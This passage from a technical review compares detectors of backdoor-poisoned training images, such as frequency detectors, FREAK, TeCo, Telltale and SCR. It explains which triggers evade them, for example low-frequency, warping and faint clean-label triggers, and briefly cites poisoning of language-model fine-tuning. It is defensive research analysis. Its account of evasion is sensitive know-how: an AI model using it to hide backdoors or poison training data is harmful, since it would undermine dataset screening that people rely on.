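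Tuning probably also made the detector wrongly flag more clean images on CIFAR-10 than on GTSRB. Screening with the tuned detector cut attack success from 97.3% to 19.7%, so it must have missed about a fifth of the poisoned images. With a detection rate near 79% and an accuracy of 82.5%, the half-and-half formula gives a false-positive rate of about 14%, compared with 2.3% before tuning. This is an estimate because the study does not report the detection rate for this test.

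The study gives no pixel detector's score on the smooth triggers either, so it is unknown whether frequencies keep their advantage there.

### Why low frequencies hide a trigger

Clean photographs vary most at low frequencies, so a small change there looks like normal variation. In the random-step model of a 32-pixel row, a change that shifts coefficient 31 by four standard deviations would, if applied to coefficient 1 instead, shift it by only 0.2 standard deviations.

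A low-frequency trigger can still be detectable if it is strong enough or if the detector has learned its pattern. A fixed trigger shifts many coefficients in a particular combination that few photographs have. This probably explains the result for the single filtered trigger on CIFAR-10. The detector could learn that one combination, but this did not help it detect a different pattern.

### Two studies that disagree

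Two studies from 2023 ran the frequency detector on smooth triggers of the kind that Zeng and colleagues introduced, and got very different results. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, used it as a baseline for a method of their own. So did Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. These are the detector's AUCs on CIFAR-10 test images. The second study attacked two kinds of classifier and has two figures where the results differ:

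| Trigger | Huang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Blended picture | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Smooth trigger | 0.48 | 0.89 and 0.83 |
| Image warping (WaNet) | 0.97 | 0.57 and 0.51 |

Liu and colleagues expected the detector to fail on the smooth trigger, but it did well when they treated its output as a score and varied the threshold. Presumably it gave most smooth-trigger images higher scores than clean ones, but often not high enough to pass the usual threshold. On three other collections of small images, including GTSRB, its AUC for smooth triggers was between 0.84 and 0.96.

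A detector with an AUC of 0.89 catches only about 27% of poisoned images when it flags 1% of clean ones, assuming the scores of clean and poisoned images follow bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumption, the BadNets AUC of 0.99 corresponds to about 82% detection at the same false-positive rate. The untuned detector's 55% detection at 11% false positives on GTSRB corresponds to an AUC of about 0.83.

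Huang and colleagues' chance-level result is an AUC, which covers every threshold, so the choice of threshold cannot explain it. Their detector may have been weaker, since it also did worse on the patch and the blended picture. The triggers may have differed too. The frequency detector does not use the classifier, and in the study by Liu and colleagues its scores for patches and blends are identical for both classifiers. Its scores for the smooth trigger differ between the classifiers, which suggests that each classifier had its own version of that trigger and that some versions are easier to detect than others.

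Most of the evidence on image warping is against the high figure. *BeniFul* (2024) also reports that the frequency detector has difficulty with WaNet. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, WaNet's attack success was 93% without a defence and still 86% after the frequency detector had filtered the training set. Liu and colleagues found AUCs between 0.43 and 0.48 on the GTSRB and CIFAR-100 collections, so the detector rated warped images as slightly cleaner than untouched ones. A possible reason is that warping, which recalculates pixels from their neighbours, acts as a very light blur.

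The filtering experiment in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* also shows that an attack can still work when the detector catches most of the poisoned images. The detector caught about nine in ten images with a blended trigger, yet the attack succeeded 34% of the time on models trained on the filtered data. The detector caught every image poisoned with BadNets, and that attack succeeded 0.7% of the time after filtering.

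Smooth patterns other than the 2021 triggers can also be hard to detect. Huang and colleagues found test AUCs of 0.56 for a sine wave laid over the picture and 0.68 for a photo-app colour filter, neither of which has sharp edges.

Low-frequency triggers are now a standard test. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) includes one among seven attacks from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and results. It also warns that some of BackdoorBench's published results must be data-entry errors, because three other attacks have identical figures at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 1%.

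### FREAK: which frequencies does the model use?

A frequency detector can also examine the suspect model. Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't FREAK Out*, reasoned that a backdoored model must pay attention to the trigger's frequencies when the trigger is present. Their detector, FREAK, looks for unusual attention instead of unusual image content. It works as follows:

1. Give the image to the model and note the score of the class it predicts. Compute the gradient of that score with respect to each Fourier magnitude. The gradient tells how much the score would change if that frequency became slightly stronger.
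2. Mark the 5,000 frequencies with the largest gradients. Add up the marks within small blocks of the frequency table, which gives a coarse map of where the model is most sensitive.
3. Average the marked frequencies of 32 clean images to make a reference map. Measure how far the new image's map is from it with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of work needed to rearrange one distribution into another.
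4. Measure the same distance for 128 other clean images and fit a bell curve to the results.
5. Calculate how likely the new image's distance is under that curve, on a logarithmic scale. Flag the image if the result is more than one standard deviation from the average for clean images.

FREAK therefore needs the trained model and 160 clean images, but no examples of triggers, real or imitation. Hammoud and colleagues tested it on photographs from ImageNet, with 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean images for each attack:

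| Trigger | Detection rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| CYO, at frequencies to which the network is sensitive | 99.3% | 1.6% |
| FTrojan, at middle and high frequencies | 100% | 1.4% |
| FIBA, at low frequencies | 90.2% | 5.3% |
| BadNets patch | 96.6% | 2.7% |
| SIG, a sine wave | 84.5% | 4.7% |
| Blended picture | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| WaNet | 2.3% | 2.0% |

The false-positive rates may legitimately differ here. Each attack produced a different model, and FREAK's scores for clean images depend on the model.

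Hammoud and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 5% when describing the set-up but as 10% when reporting the attacks on frequencies. The discrepancy probably matters little, since FREAK judges one image at a time and those attacks had success rates of at least 95% at the settings used. But a backdoor learned from fewer images could be weaker and harder to see in the gradients.

FREAK is good at detecting patches and triggers at unusual frequencies, but against WaNet it is no better than flagging images at random. The weaker result for FIBA has a reason similar to the variance argument. A clean network also relies mainly on low frequencies, so a model that relies on a low-frequency trigger does not look unusual.

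When Hammoud and colleagues raised FREAK's threshold from one standard deviation to four, false positives fell to about 1% for both FTrojan and FIBA. FREAK still caught every image with the FTrojan trigger, but its detection rate for FIBA fell to 65%.

The FREAK paper attributes its good result on the sine wave to the wave's high frequency. This is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 0.56 that Huang and colleagues found with the 2021 detector, which should easily detect a strong high-frequency wave. The two studies may have used waves of different frequencies, or FREAK may have succeeded because the model relied on a few specific frequencies, whether or not they were high.

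FREAK's false-positive rates may also be higher on other images than the 1.4% to 5.3% measured in tests. If the distances of clean images followed a bell curve, the one-standard-deviation rule would flag about 12% of them. The tested rates could be lower because a few clean images had very large distances, which would widen the range that the rule accepts.

### Blur and compression do not remove it

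A defender who cannot detect a trigger might try to destroy it. Hammoud and colleagues tested this by applying light blur and JPEG compression to CIFAR-10 inputs. Attack success fell to zero for FTrojan and CYO but stayed at 93% for the low-frequency FIBA trigger. Clean accuracy also fell, from about 93% to 84% with compression and to 65% with blur in the FIBA test.

Nearly all the attack success rates in this comparison are multiples of one fourteenth (93%, for example, is 13 out of 14), so each test may have used only 14 images. The difference between 0 and 13 successes is still too large to be chance, but smaller differences mean little.

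Hammoud and colleagues did better with a method based on FREAK's gradients. They deleted the quarter of the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive and had a second network fill them in. FIBA's attack success rate fell from 97% to 15%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90.0%. The method did much worse on the larger ImageNet images.

### Faint triggers in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of frequency detectors come mostly from papers that introduce new attacks. Researchers who introduce an attack have an incentive to show that existing detectors fail, and little reason to tune them carefully.

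*3S-Attack* (2025) reports that a frequency detector like the 2021 one accepted 98.5% of clean images but failed to recognise a trigger that alters only a few frequency components. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that FREAK, tested against a faint pattern, had detection rates of 49% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with false-positive rates of 14% and 7%.

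That faint pattern has its energy at high frequencies, where FREAK did best in 2023, so low strength alone can be enough to defeat a frequency detector. The 14% of clean images flagged on CIFAR-10 is close to the 12% expected from FREAK's rule under a bell curve, and far above the rates in the original tests.

In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026), a linear detector using log Fourier magnitudes had a balanced accuracy of 59% to 87%, depending on the trigger. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images the detector accepts, so guessing gives 50%. The detection rate is about 17 percentage points above the false-positive rate at 59% balanced accuracy, and 74 points above it at 87%.

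These were favourable conditions, because the detector was trained and tested on the same trigger. When Li and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on another, balanced accuracy was 52.5%. They caution that other frequency detectors might transfer better, since they tried only a linear one.

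## Do detectors that use the trained model avoid the trade-off?

Detectors that use the trained model avoid the trade-off only partly. They examine how a network trained on the suspect data responds to each image. In recent tests, some of them caught warped and faint triggers while flagging fewer than 2% of clean images on average. But they need a model that has learned the backdoor, most also need images known to be clean, and a faint enough trigger can evade them. Even when the average false-positive rate is low, they can flag a large share of the clean images under a single label.

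### How training amplifies a faint trigger

Training strengthens a network's response to anything that predicts the label, including a trigger that is faint in the pixels. Activation clustering and spectral signatures rely on this effect.

In *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger is added to a clean image. Across different attacks and poisoning rates on CIFAR-10, the change in the most affected neurons correlated at 0.71 with the AUC of several detectors, so this measure of backdoor strength accounted for about half of the variation in AUC. Lowering the poisoning rate from 5% to 1% and making the blended trigger fainter reduced the average AUC of two detectors from about 0.98 to about 0.7.

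An attacker can accept a weaker backdoor in exchange for a lower risk of detection. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues trained the network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that still work well after the most damaging small change to them. This strengthened the neurons that respond to the trigger and raised detection rates by an average of 34 percentage points.

However, a strong backdoor can still go undetected. In the CIFAR-10 test where activation clustering and spectral signatures both failed, the attack succeeded almost every time. Tamang found that combining the two methods' scores also failed.

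### The same triggers, with and without a model

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison with an image-only detector, using the 2021 frequency detector as a baseline for their own method, TeCo. TeCo screens the inputs of a trained model using only the model's predicted labels. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to each image, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, and records how severe each has to be to change the prediction. A trigger tends to survive some corruptions much better than others, so TeCo flags images for which these severities vary widely.

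These are results for one classifier on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Trigger | Frequency detection | Frequency false positives | TeCo detection | TeCo false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 92 | 2 | 95 | 11 |
| Blended picture | 88 | 7 | 100 | 10 |
| Smooth trigger | 71 | 10 | 99 | 11 |
| Image warping (WaNet) | 48 | 38 | 91 | 10 |
| Pattern generated for each image | 99 | 1 | 95 | 10 |
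| Mean of all seven attacks tested | 78 | 11 | 97 | 12 |

TeCo's advantage is largest on smooth triggers and warping, which add little fine detail. On patches, the frequency detector catches nearly as many poisoned images as TeCo and flags far fewer clean ones. Across all datasets and classifiers, Liu and colleagues report a mean AUC of 0.943 for TeCo, about 10% higher than the next best method.

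The figures in the table use the best threshold for each attack, which a defender would not know. With one threshold for all attacks, TeCo's average accuracy on convolutional networks was 86%, compared with 80% for the frequency detector. On CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, the frequency detector did better, with 81% compared with TeCo's 74%.

Larger images did not always help the frequency detector. On 224×224 photographs with a BadNets patch, it caught 44% of poisoned images and flagged 40% of clean ones, so it did little better than guessing. TeCo caught all of the poisoned images and flagged 4% of the clean ones. The patch may have been too small to noticeably change the spectrum of such a large image.

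The frequency detector has an advantage when the backdoor affects every class, because it examines only the image and is unaffected by the number of target labels. Liu and colleagues tested an attack on German traffic signs in which the trigger moves each class to a different label. TeCo's mean AUC fell to 0.77, while the frequency detector's was 0.79.

### Telltale: a spectrum of the training history

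Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, presented a method called Telltale at a security conference in 2025. It uses a Fourier transform, but the frequencies describe changes during training, not patterns in the image. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data. After each pass through the data, record every image's loss, which measures how badly the network's output fits the label.
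2. Keep only the losses from after training has levelled off. In one test, this meant passes 93 to 120.
3. Compress each image's remaining loss history with a small neural network designed for sequences.
4. Apply a Fourier transform to the result and keep the amplitude and phase of each frequency.
5. Group the images with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves isolated points as outliers. Unlike k-means, it can find a single group when the data are clean.

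A simple rule such as "poisoned images have low loss" does not work. Gao and colleagues found that poisoned images had lower loss than clean ones in an ordinary patch attack, but often had higher loss when the trigger worked on only one class of image.

Removing the Fourier transform reduced detection of a simple trigger from 99.9% to 83.3% and raised false positives from 0.17% to 40.1%. But the transform alone should not change the groups DBSCAN finds if the search radius is adjusted to match, because DBSCAN uses only distances and the transform preserves them apart from a constant factor. The gain may come from splitting each coefficient into amplitude and phase, which is a non-linear step. It may also come partly from scale, because the software function used for the transform multiplies distances by about 5.5 for a sequence of 30 numbers, and the paper does not mention adjusting the radius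 when the transform was removed.

The main results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | Share of images poisoned | Detection rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Blended picture | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| Image warping (WaNet) | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| Patch that works on one class only | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| Narcissus, a clean-label attack | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
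| Adaptive blend | 0.3% | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| None (clean data) | 0% | – | 1.24% |

According to the paper's abstract, detection is at least 95.52% and false positives are at most 0.61% in every evaluation. The last two rows are exceptions, as is a test on spoken digits with 94.65% detection. The differences are small, but the false positives on clean data matter because most datasets are probably not poisoned.

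Adaptive blend is an existing attack that makes the features of clean and poisoned images hard to separate. It was not designed to disguise loss histories, so this test does not show how well Telltale would do against an attacker who knows how Telltale works.

Gao and colleagues argue that the poisoned images Telltale missed had no backdoor effect. With warping, the trained model did not give the attacker's label to 40 of the 67 missed images. That explains most of the misses, but the model did give the attacker's label to the other 27.

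### SCR: subtracting what clean images explain

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use the network's features instead of its loss history. Like the steganalysis filters that subtract what a pixel's neighbours predict, SCR subtracts what clean images predict. It proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and take the features of every image from a late layer. Do the same for 30 clean reference images per class.
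2. Rebuild each suspect image's features as a weighted average of the references with the same label, using the weights that give the closest match.
3. Subtract the rebuilt features from the real ones to get a residual.
4. Within each label, look for a group of residuals shifted in a common direction. Select the label for filtering if its shift is much larger than is typical of the other labels.
5. Score each image under a selected label by how far its residual points in the shared direction. Flag it if the score is well above those of the clean references, by about 2.5 standard deviations with 30 references.

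Suppose each image has only two features, and the clean references for one label are (2, 0) and (6, 0). The closest mix to a poisoned image at (5, 3) is 25% of the first reference and 75% of the second, which gives (5, 0). For another poisoned image at (3, 3), the closest mix is (3, 0). Subtracting the closest mix from each image leaves the same residual, (0, 3), which is the trigger's contribution.

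Fitting the weights to each image is essential. When the researchers used only the nearest reference instead, the mean detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 18.1%.

The tests of SCR covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine of those attacks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. Mean detection rates were 99.7% on CIFAR-10, 99.9% on CIFAR-100 and 99.8% on Tiny ImageNet, with mean false-positive rates of 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23%. On unpoisoned data, SCR selected no label and removed nothing.

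### Where SCR's false positives fall

These averages understate the share of clean images lost from the label under attack. SCR filters only the labels it selects, normally one. On CIFAR-100, each label has 1% of the images, so a false-positive rate of 0.43% over the whole dataset amounts to about 43% of the selected label's clean images. The same calculation gives about a fifth on CIFAR-10 and nearly half on Tiny ImageNet.

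An ablation supports this reading. Without label selection, SCR filtered every label and flagged 47% to 63% of all clean images. Selecting labels confines the false alarms to one label but does not make the test for individual images much more precise.

The effect on a retrained model was nevertheless modest. The researchers removed the flagged images and trained a new network on the rest. These are the mean results, in per cent, compared with removing exactly the poisoned images:

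| Dataset | Attack success after SCR | Overall accuracy, SCR | Overall accuracy, exact removal | Target-label accuracy, SCR | Target-label accuracy, exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 94.61 | 94.87 | 92.95 | 95.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 74.75 | 74.62 | 86.33 | 89.89 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.12 | 63.11 | 62.98 | 85.78 | 88.22 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy on the attacked label was two to four points lower than with exact removal. Randomly removing the same number of images from each label left attack success between 60% and 94%.

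### Eight other model-based detectors

Yang and colleagues also ran eight existing detectors, which look for different signs of a backdoor:

- PSBD randomly switches off neurons and measures how much the prediction shifts.
- SCAn separates each image's features into a part for its class and a part for ordinary variation.
- Beatrix measures how activations vary together.
- FLARE combines activations from many layers.
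- AGPD compares the directions of gradients.
- CT trains on deliberately mislabelled clean images, so that the network can still fit the poisoned images but struggles with ordinary ones.
- SPECTRE whitens the features before looking for outliers. In this test, the researchers told it the target label and the number of poisoned images.
- SAM-Beatrix is Beatrix applied to a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation.

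The next table covers the CIFAR-10 attacks that matter most for comparison with image-only detectors. FTrojan alters DCT coefficients and WaNet warps the image. The other four are clean-label attacks: BAAT edits a meaningful attribute of the picture, COMBAT uses a trained trigger generator, LC is the attack from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, and SIG adds a sine wave. Each cell gives the detection rate and then the false-positive rate, in per cent. A dash means SCAn did not identify the poisoned label.

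| Detector | FTrojan | WaNet | BAAT | COMBAT | LC | SIG | Mean of 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 100 / 15.7 | 99.0 / 22.7 | 0.2 / 26.4 | 14.1 / 25.8 | 95.8 / 21.9 | 2.6 / 19.3 | 74.1 / 19.9 |
| SCAn | 100 / 0 | 90.0 / 0 | – | 97.6 / 0 | – | – | 40.0 / 0 |
| Beatrix | 100 / 3.7 | 58.4 / 4.6 | 89.6 / 5.1 | 94.5 / 4.5 | 100 / 3.6 | 99.4 / 2.7 | 81.2 / 3.9 |
| FLARE | 99.7 / 0 | 1.4 / 9.3 | 0 / 20.3 | 0.2 / 21.1 | 100 / 0 | 97.0 / 0 | 41.3 / 10.3 |
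| AGPD | 98.8 / 0 | 99.2 / 0 | 0 / 3.3 | 0 / 18.2 | 0 / 15.7 | 100 / 11.6 | 71.2 / 4.1 |
| CT | 100 / 0.9 | 96.8 / 3.2 | 100 / 4.9 | 90.8 / 1.7 | 100 / 1.0 | 99.4 / 3.3 | 80.3 / 2.8 |
| SPECTRE | 95.3 / 0.3 | 53.6 / 2.4 | 97.0 / 0 | 37.5 / 32.9 | 100 / 0 | 99.8 / 0 | 86.0 / 3.1 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 64.4 / 5.0 | 63.7 / 5.0 | 90.6 / 5.0 | 95.6 / 5.0 | 75.0 / 5.0 | 100 / 5.0 | 83.2 / 5.0 |
| SCR | 100 / 2.1 | 99.9 / 1.4 | 100 / 2.4 | 100 / 0.7 | 100 / 1.5 | 100 / 1.7 | 99.7 / 2.0 |

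Most of these detectors either catch nearly all of an attack's images or miss nearly all of them. The same detector can also succeed on one dataset and fail on another. CT caught every FTrojan image on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet but none on CIFAR-100. Sharpness-aware training raised Beatrix's mean detection rate by 31 points on CIFAR-100 but by only two on CIFAR-10.

The comparison favours detectors that need a strong backdoor, because the researchers included only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time. They also tested SCR against an attack designed to evade it, but reported that test in an appendix and did not include it in the averages.

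### What model-based detectors require

Screening a training set with Telltale or SCR means training one network on the poisoned data, discarding it, and training another on what remains. An image-only detector can judge a single picture before any such model exists. The methods also differ in the clean images they need and in what they assume about the attack:

| Detector | Model required | Clean images required | Main assumption |
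|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 frequency detector | None beyond the detector itself | A training set, plus 100 images to adapt to a new source | The trigger adds unusual fine detail |
| TeCo | The finished model | None, or a few to set the threshold | Corruptions affect the trigger unevenly |
| Telltale | One trained on the suspect data until well after it levels off | None | Poisoned images have distinctive loss histories |
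| SCR | One trained on the suspect data | 30 per class | The attack has a single target label |

SCR needs 30 clean images per class, which is 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Detection was worse with only a few per class. SCR also relies on the attack having a single target label, because it compares each label's shift with the typical shift. If an attacker poisoned most labels, no single label would stand out, and SCR might filter nothing. The researchers leave attacks with several targets to future work.

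Clean references can be hard to obtain. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with altered content and true labels. If 1% of a dataset consists of such images and a defender picks 100 random images that passed this inspection, the chance that at least one is poisoned is about 58%. For 300 images, it is about 93%. *SAGE* also reports that one poisoned image among 100 references made the frequency detector perform worse than random selection. The problem therefore affects image-only detectors too, unless the references come from a trusted source.

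SAGE avoids training on the suspect data. It trains a network on a separate dataset and compares each suspect image with a few images that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. Triggerless attacks alter training images so that the model misclassifies one particular test image. In its developers' tests of these attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images every time. It discarded less than 2% of the training data. However, someone must first find some poisoned images.

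### A faint trigger that most of them miss

The strongest evidence against relying on a trained model comes from the same research group as SCR. In *Checkerboard*, Yang and colleagues tested many defences on a faint clean-label trigger in just 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The backdoor succeeded about 96% of the time, so the network had clearly learned it. These detectors use the trained model or the training process:

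| Detector | Detection rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 15% |
| CT | 0% | 1.6% |
| PoisonSpot | 5% | 73.8% |
| ASSET | 25% | 38.5% |

FLARE also caught none of the poisoned images, and neither SCAn nor Beatrix identified the target label. PoisonSpot tracks how each image influences the network during training and was designed for clean-label attacks. However, it caught only one of the 20 poisoned images, flagged nearly three quarters of the clean ones, and needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory. With so few poisoned images, the features and training histories of clean images probably varied too much for the poisoned ones to stand out. The SCR tests used twelve triggers, but not this one.

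### Why the scores cannot be ranked

SCR's mean detection rate of 99.7%, Telltale's 95% to 99.9% and the frequency detector's 98.5% in 2021 are not directly comparable, because the studies used different attacks and poisoning rates. The 2021 test did not include image warping, and SCR's average covers attacks on which Telltale has no published score in these studies.

Even the same detector can have very different detection rates on the same attack and dataset. Gao and colleagues tested CT against the adaptive blend attack on CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of images poisoned, and it caught 93% of the poisoned images. When Yang and colleagues tested it with 1% poisoned, it caught none. Both studies used a ResNet-18 network. The poisoning rate, the clean images supplied to CT or some detail of its training may explain the difference, but neither study tested which of these was responsible.

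## What does it cost to discard clean images, and where should the threshold be set?

The 2021 frequency detectors achieved a detection rate of about 98.5% and a false-positive rate of about 2.3% on familiar photographs. At those rates, a detector screening a training set of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, would remove 492 of the poisoned images and leave eight. It would also remove about 1,140 clean images, so only 30% of the images it flagged would be poisoned.

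The same arithmetic for other pairs of rates from Zeng and colleagues gives:

| Source of the rates | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Poisoned images left | Clean images removed | Share of flagged images that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies, familiar photographs | 98.5% | 2.3% | 8 | 1,140 | 30% |
| Frequencies, German signs | 98.1% | 12.1% | 10 | 5,990 | 7.6% |
| Frequencies, trained on CIFAR-10 and run on German signs | 99.2% | 63.2% | 4 | 31,280 | 1.6% |
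| Pixels, CIFAR-10 | 26.3% | 1.85% | 370 | 920 | 13% |
| Pixels, faces | 79% | 67% | 105 | 33,170 | 1.2% |

At the rates for face images, the pixel detector discards 67% of the dataset and still leaves 105 poisoned images. Deleting the same share at random would leave 165.

The first row uses an average over many triggers. The frequency detector caught only 90.5% of the white squares on CIFAR-10, which would leave about 48 of 500 undetected.

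### Rare poison makes most alarms false

The ratio of poisoned to clean images among those flagged is

(p / (1 − p)) × (D / F)

where p is the poisoned fraction, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. For the first detector in the table, D / F is about 43. At 1% poisoning there are 99 clean images for each poisoned one, so the ratio among flagged images is 43 to 99. With only 50 poisoned images it is 43 to 999:

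| Source of the rates | Poisoned images left, of 50 | Clean images removed | Share of flagged images that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies, familiar photographs | 1 | 1,150 | 4.1% |
| Pixels, CIFAR-10 | 37 | 920 | 1.4% |
| Pixels, faces | 10 | 33,470 | 0.1% |

The number of clean images lost hardly changes with the poisoning rate, because it depends only on the clean images. For half of the flagged images to be poisoned, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the poisoning rate.

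### How many poisoned images can a defender afford to leave?

If the attack uses a simple patch with false labels, probably a few dozen poisoned images at most can safely remain in the training set. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* repeated the original BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, and about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough for a very effective backdoor. Eight remaining images would probably be too few for that attack, and 370 would be plenty. The 48 remaining images with white squares are too close to 75 to be reassuring.

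A high detection rate also does not protect against an attacker who poisons more images. If 5,000 of the 50,000 images carry the trigger, a detector that catches 98.5% of them leaves 75. *BackdoorBench* (2024) tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10. With activation clustering, spectral signatures and several other filtering defences, attack success mostly rose with the poisoning rate, probably because the filters missed more images. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026), a filter that removed 99% of the poisoned recordings still left 54, and a few dozen were enough to make attack success rise sharply.

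Some attacks need far fewer poisoned images. The faint Checkerboard trigger worked with 20, and Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single training example can be enough. Their attacker picks a random direction, which is likely to be almost at right angles to every clean example, and adds one very long example along it. For a linear classifier, the proof requires this example to be longer than nτR, where n is the number of training examples, R is the length of the longest clean one, and τ is a bound on how closely any clean example lines up with the chosen direction. With 50,000 examples of 3,072 values each and 95% confidence, τ is about 0.088, so the poisoned example has to be about 4,400 times as long as the longest clean one, which would make it brighter than any valid photograph. The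 attack worked in experiments with much shorter examples than the proof requires, but Peinemann and colleagues did not test whether a detector would notice them.

Discarding clean images raises the share of poison among the images that remain, but this share seems to matter less than the number of poisoned images. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) tested models that learn to match images with captions and found that 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With 75, the attack held up until the dataset reached about a million examples and then weakened. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the same pattern for fine-tuning a language model, where the amount of clean data made little difference.

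Some networks are harder to poison. According to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), attacks on some public vision transformers succeeded only 40–70% of the time at 1% poisoning, and lower poisoning rates generally failed. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) found that none of three triggers produced a working backdoor at 0.1% poisoning. The number of poisoned images that can safely remain after filtering may therefore depend on the architecture.

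It also matters which poisoned images remain. Han and colleagues compared several filters on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, the same numbers as in the worked example. The attack, gradient matching, is a triggerless one. These are the averages over 20 trials at a medium strength of attack:

| Filter | Images removed | Poisoned images caught | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
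| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

Deep k-NN flags images whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours, and EPIC drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest. Both left more than 430 poisoned images in the data, yet the attack nearly always failed. They may have removed the few images that contributed most to the attack. With 20 trials, an attack success rate of 5% is one success and 10% is two, so the differences between the filters are too small to show which works better.

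### What the lost clean images were worth

In that comparison, Deep k-NN removed less than half a percent of the images, yet the model lost almost five percentage points of accuracy. Removing so few images can hardly explain the drop. The defended models may have been trained differently from the undefended one. Comparing the filters with each other gives a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by discarding images. EPIC removed 40% of the dataset, and its model was about two points less accurate than Deep k-NN's.

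Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, measured the cost directly by deleting random images and training new networks on the rest. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Images kept | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, worst class | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100, worst class | Tiny ImageNet, average | Tiny ImageNet, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 | 35.8 | 61.6 | 17.8 |
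| 80% | 91.7 | 82.2 | 68.2 | 33.0 | 59.7 | 17.3 |
| 50% | 89.6 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 10.0 |
| 30% | 86.8 | 75.5 | 59.1 | 24.7 | 47.8 | 8.7 |

Losing a fifth of the images lowers accuracy by one to two points on average, so losing 2.3% at random would barely change it. Losing 67%, as would happen at the pixel detector's rates on faces, would lower it by roughly the 6 to 14 points in the last row. The drop is larger on datasets with few images per class.

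But detectors don't remove images at random. Vysogorets and colleagues also tested GraNd, a method that deletes the images that produce the smallest gradients early in training, which are mostly easy ones. With 80% of images kept, GraNd did slightly better than random deletion. With 30% kept, models trained on its selection scored 40.4% on CIFAR-100, against 59.1% for random deletion, and the worst class on Tiny ImageNet fell to 1.0%. A frequency detector would more likely remove sharp or grainy images than easy ones, so these figures don't transfer directly. They show, though, that two filters that delete the same number of images can reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

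False alarms are an obvious danger when they fall on one class. If all 1,140 clean images in the worked example came from a single CIFAR-10 class, it would lose almost a quarter of its images. On CIFAR-100, where each class has 500 images, the same number would remove two whole classes and part of a third. SCR's retrained models had a mild version of this problem, losing accuracy mainly on the attacked label. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* warns that its own filter may flag small classes more often, because a network's loss on their images can be erratic. Deleting the flagged images would make those classes even smaller.

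In Han and colleagues' tests of backdoor attacks, deleting too many images made the model much less accurate. FLARE had the lowest attack success on three of four triggers, between 7% and 10%, but the retrained models were only 46% to 55% accurate. SAGE kept accuracy above 94% on those three triggers but left attack success at 27% to 46%, so neither method would be good enough for a defender.

A defence can also lower a model's accuracy when the training data contains no poison. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) ran a defence called HARVEY on clean datasets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 93.87% to 93.79%. On German traffic signs it fell from 98.10% to 97.38%, which means over a third more misread signs. For text, *GradSentry* (2026) reports a filter that kept 97.2% of clean examples on average over four datasets but only 89.4% on the hardest one.

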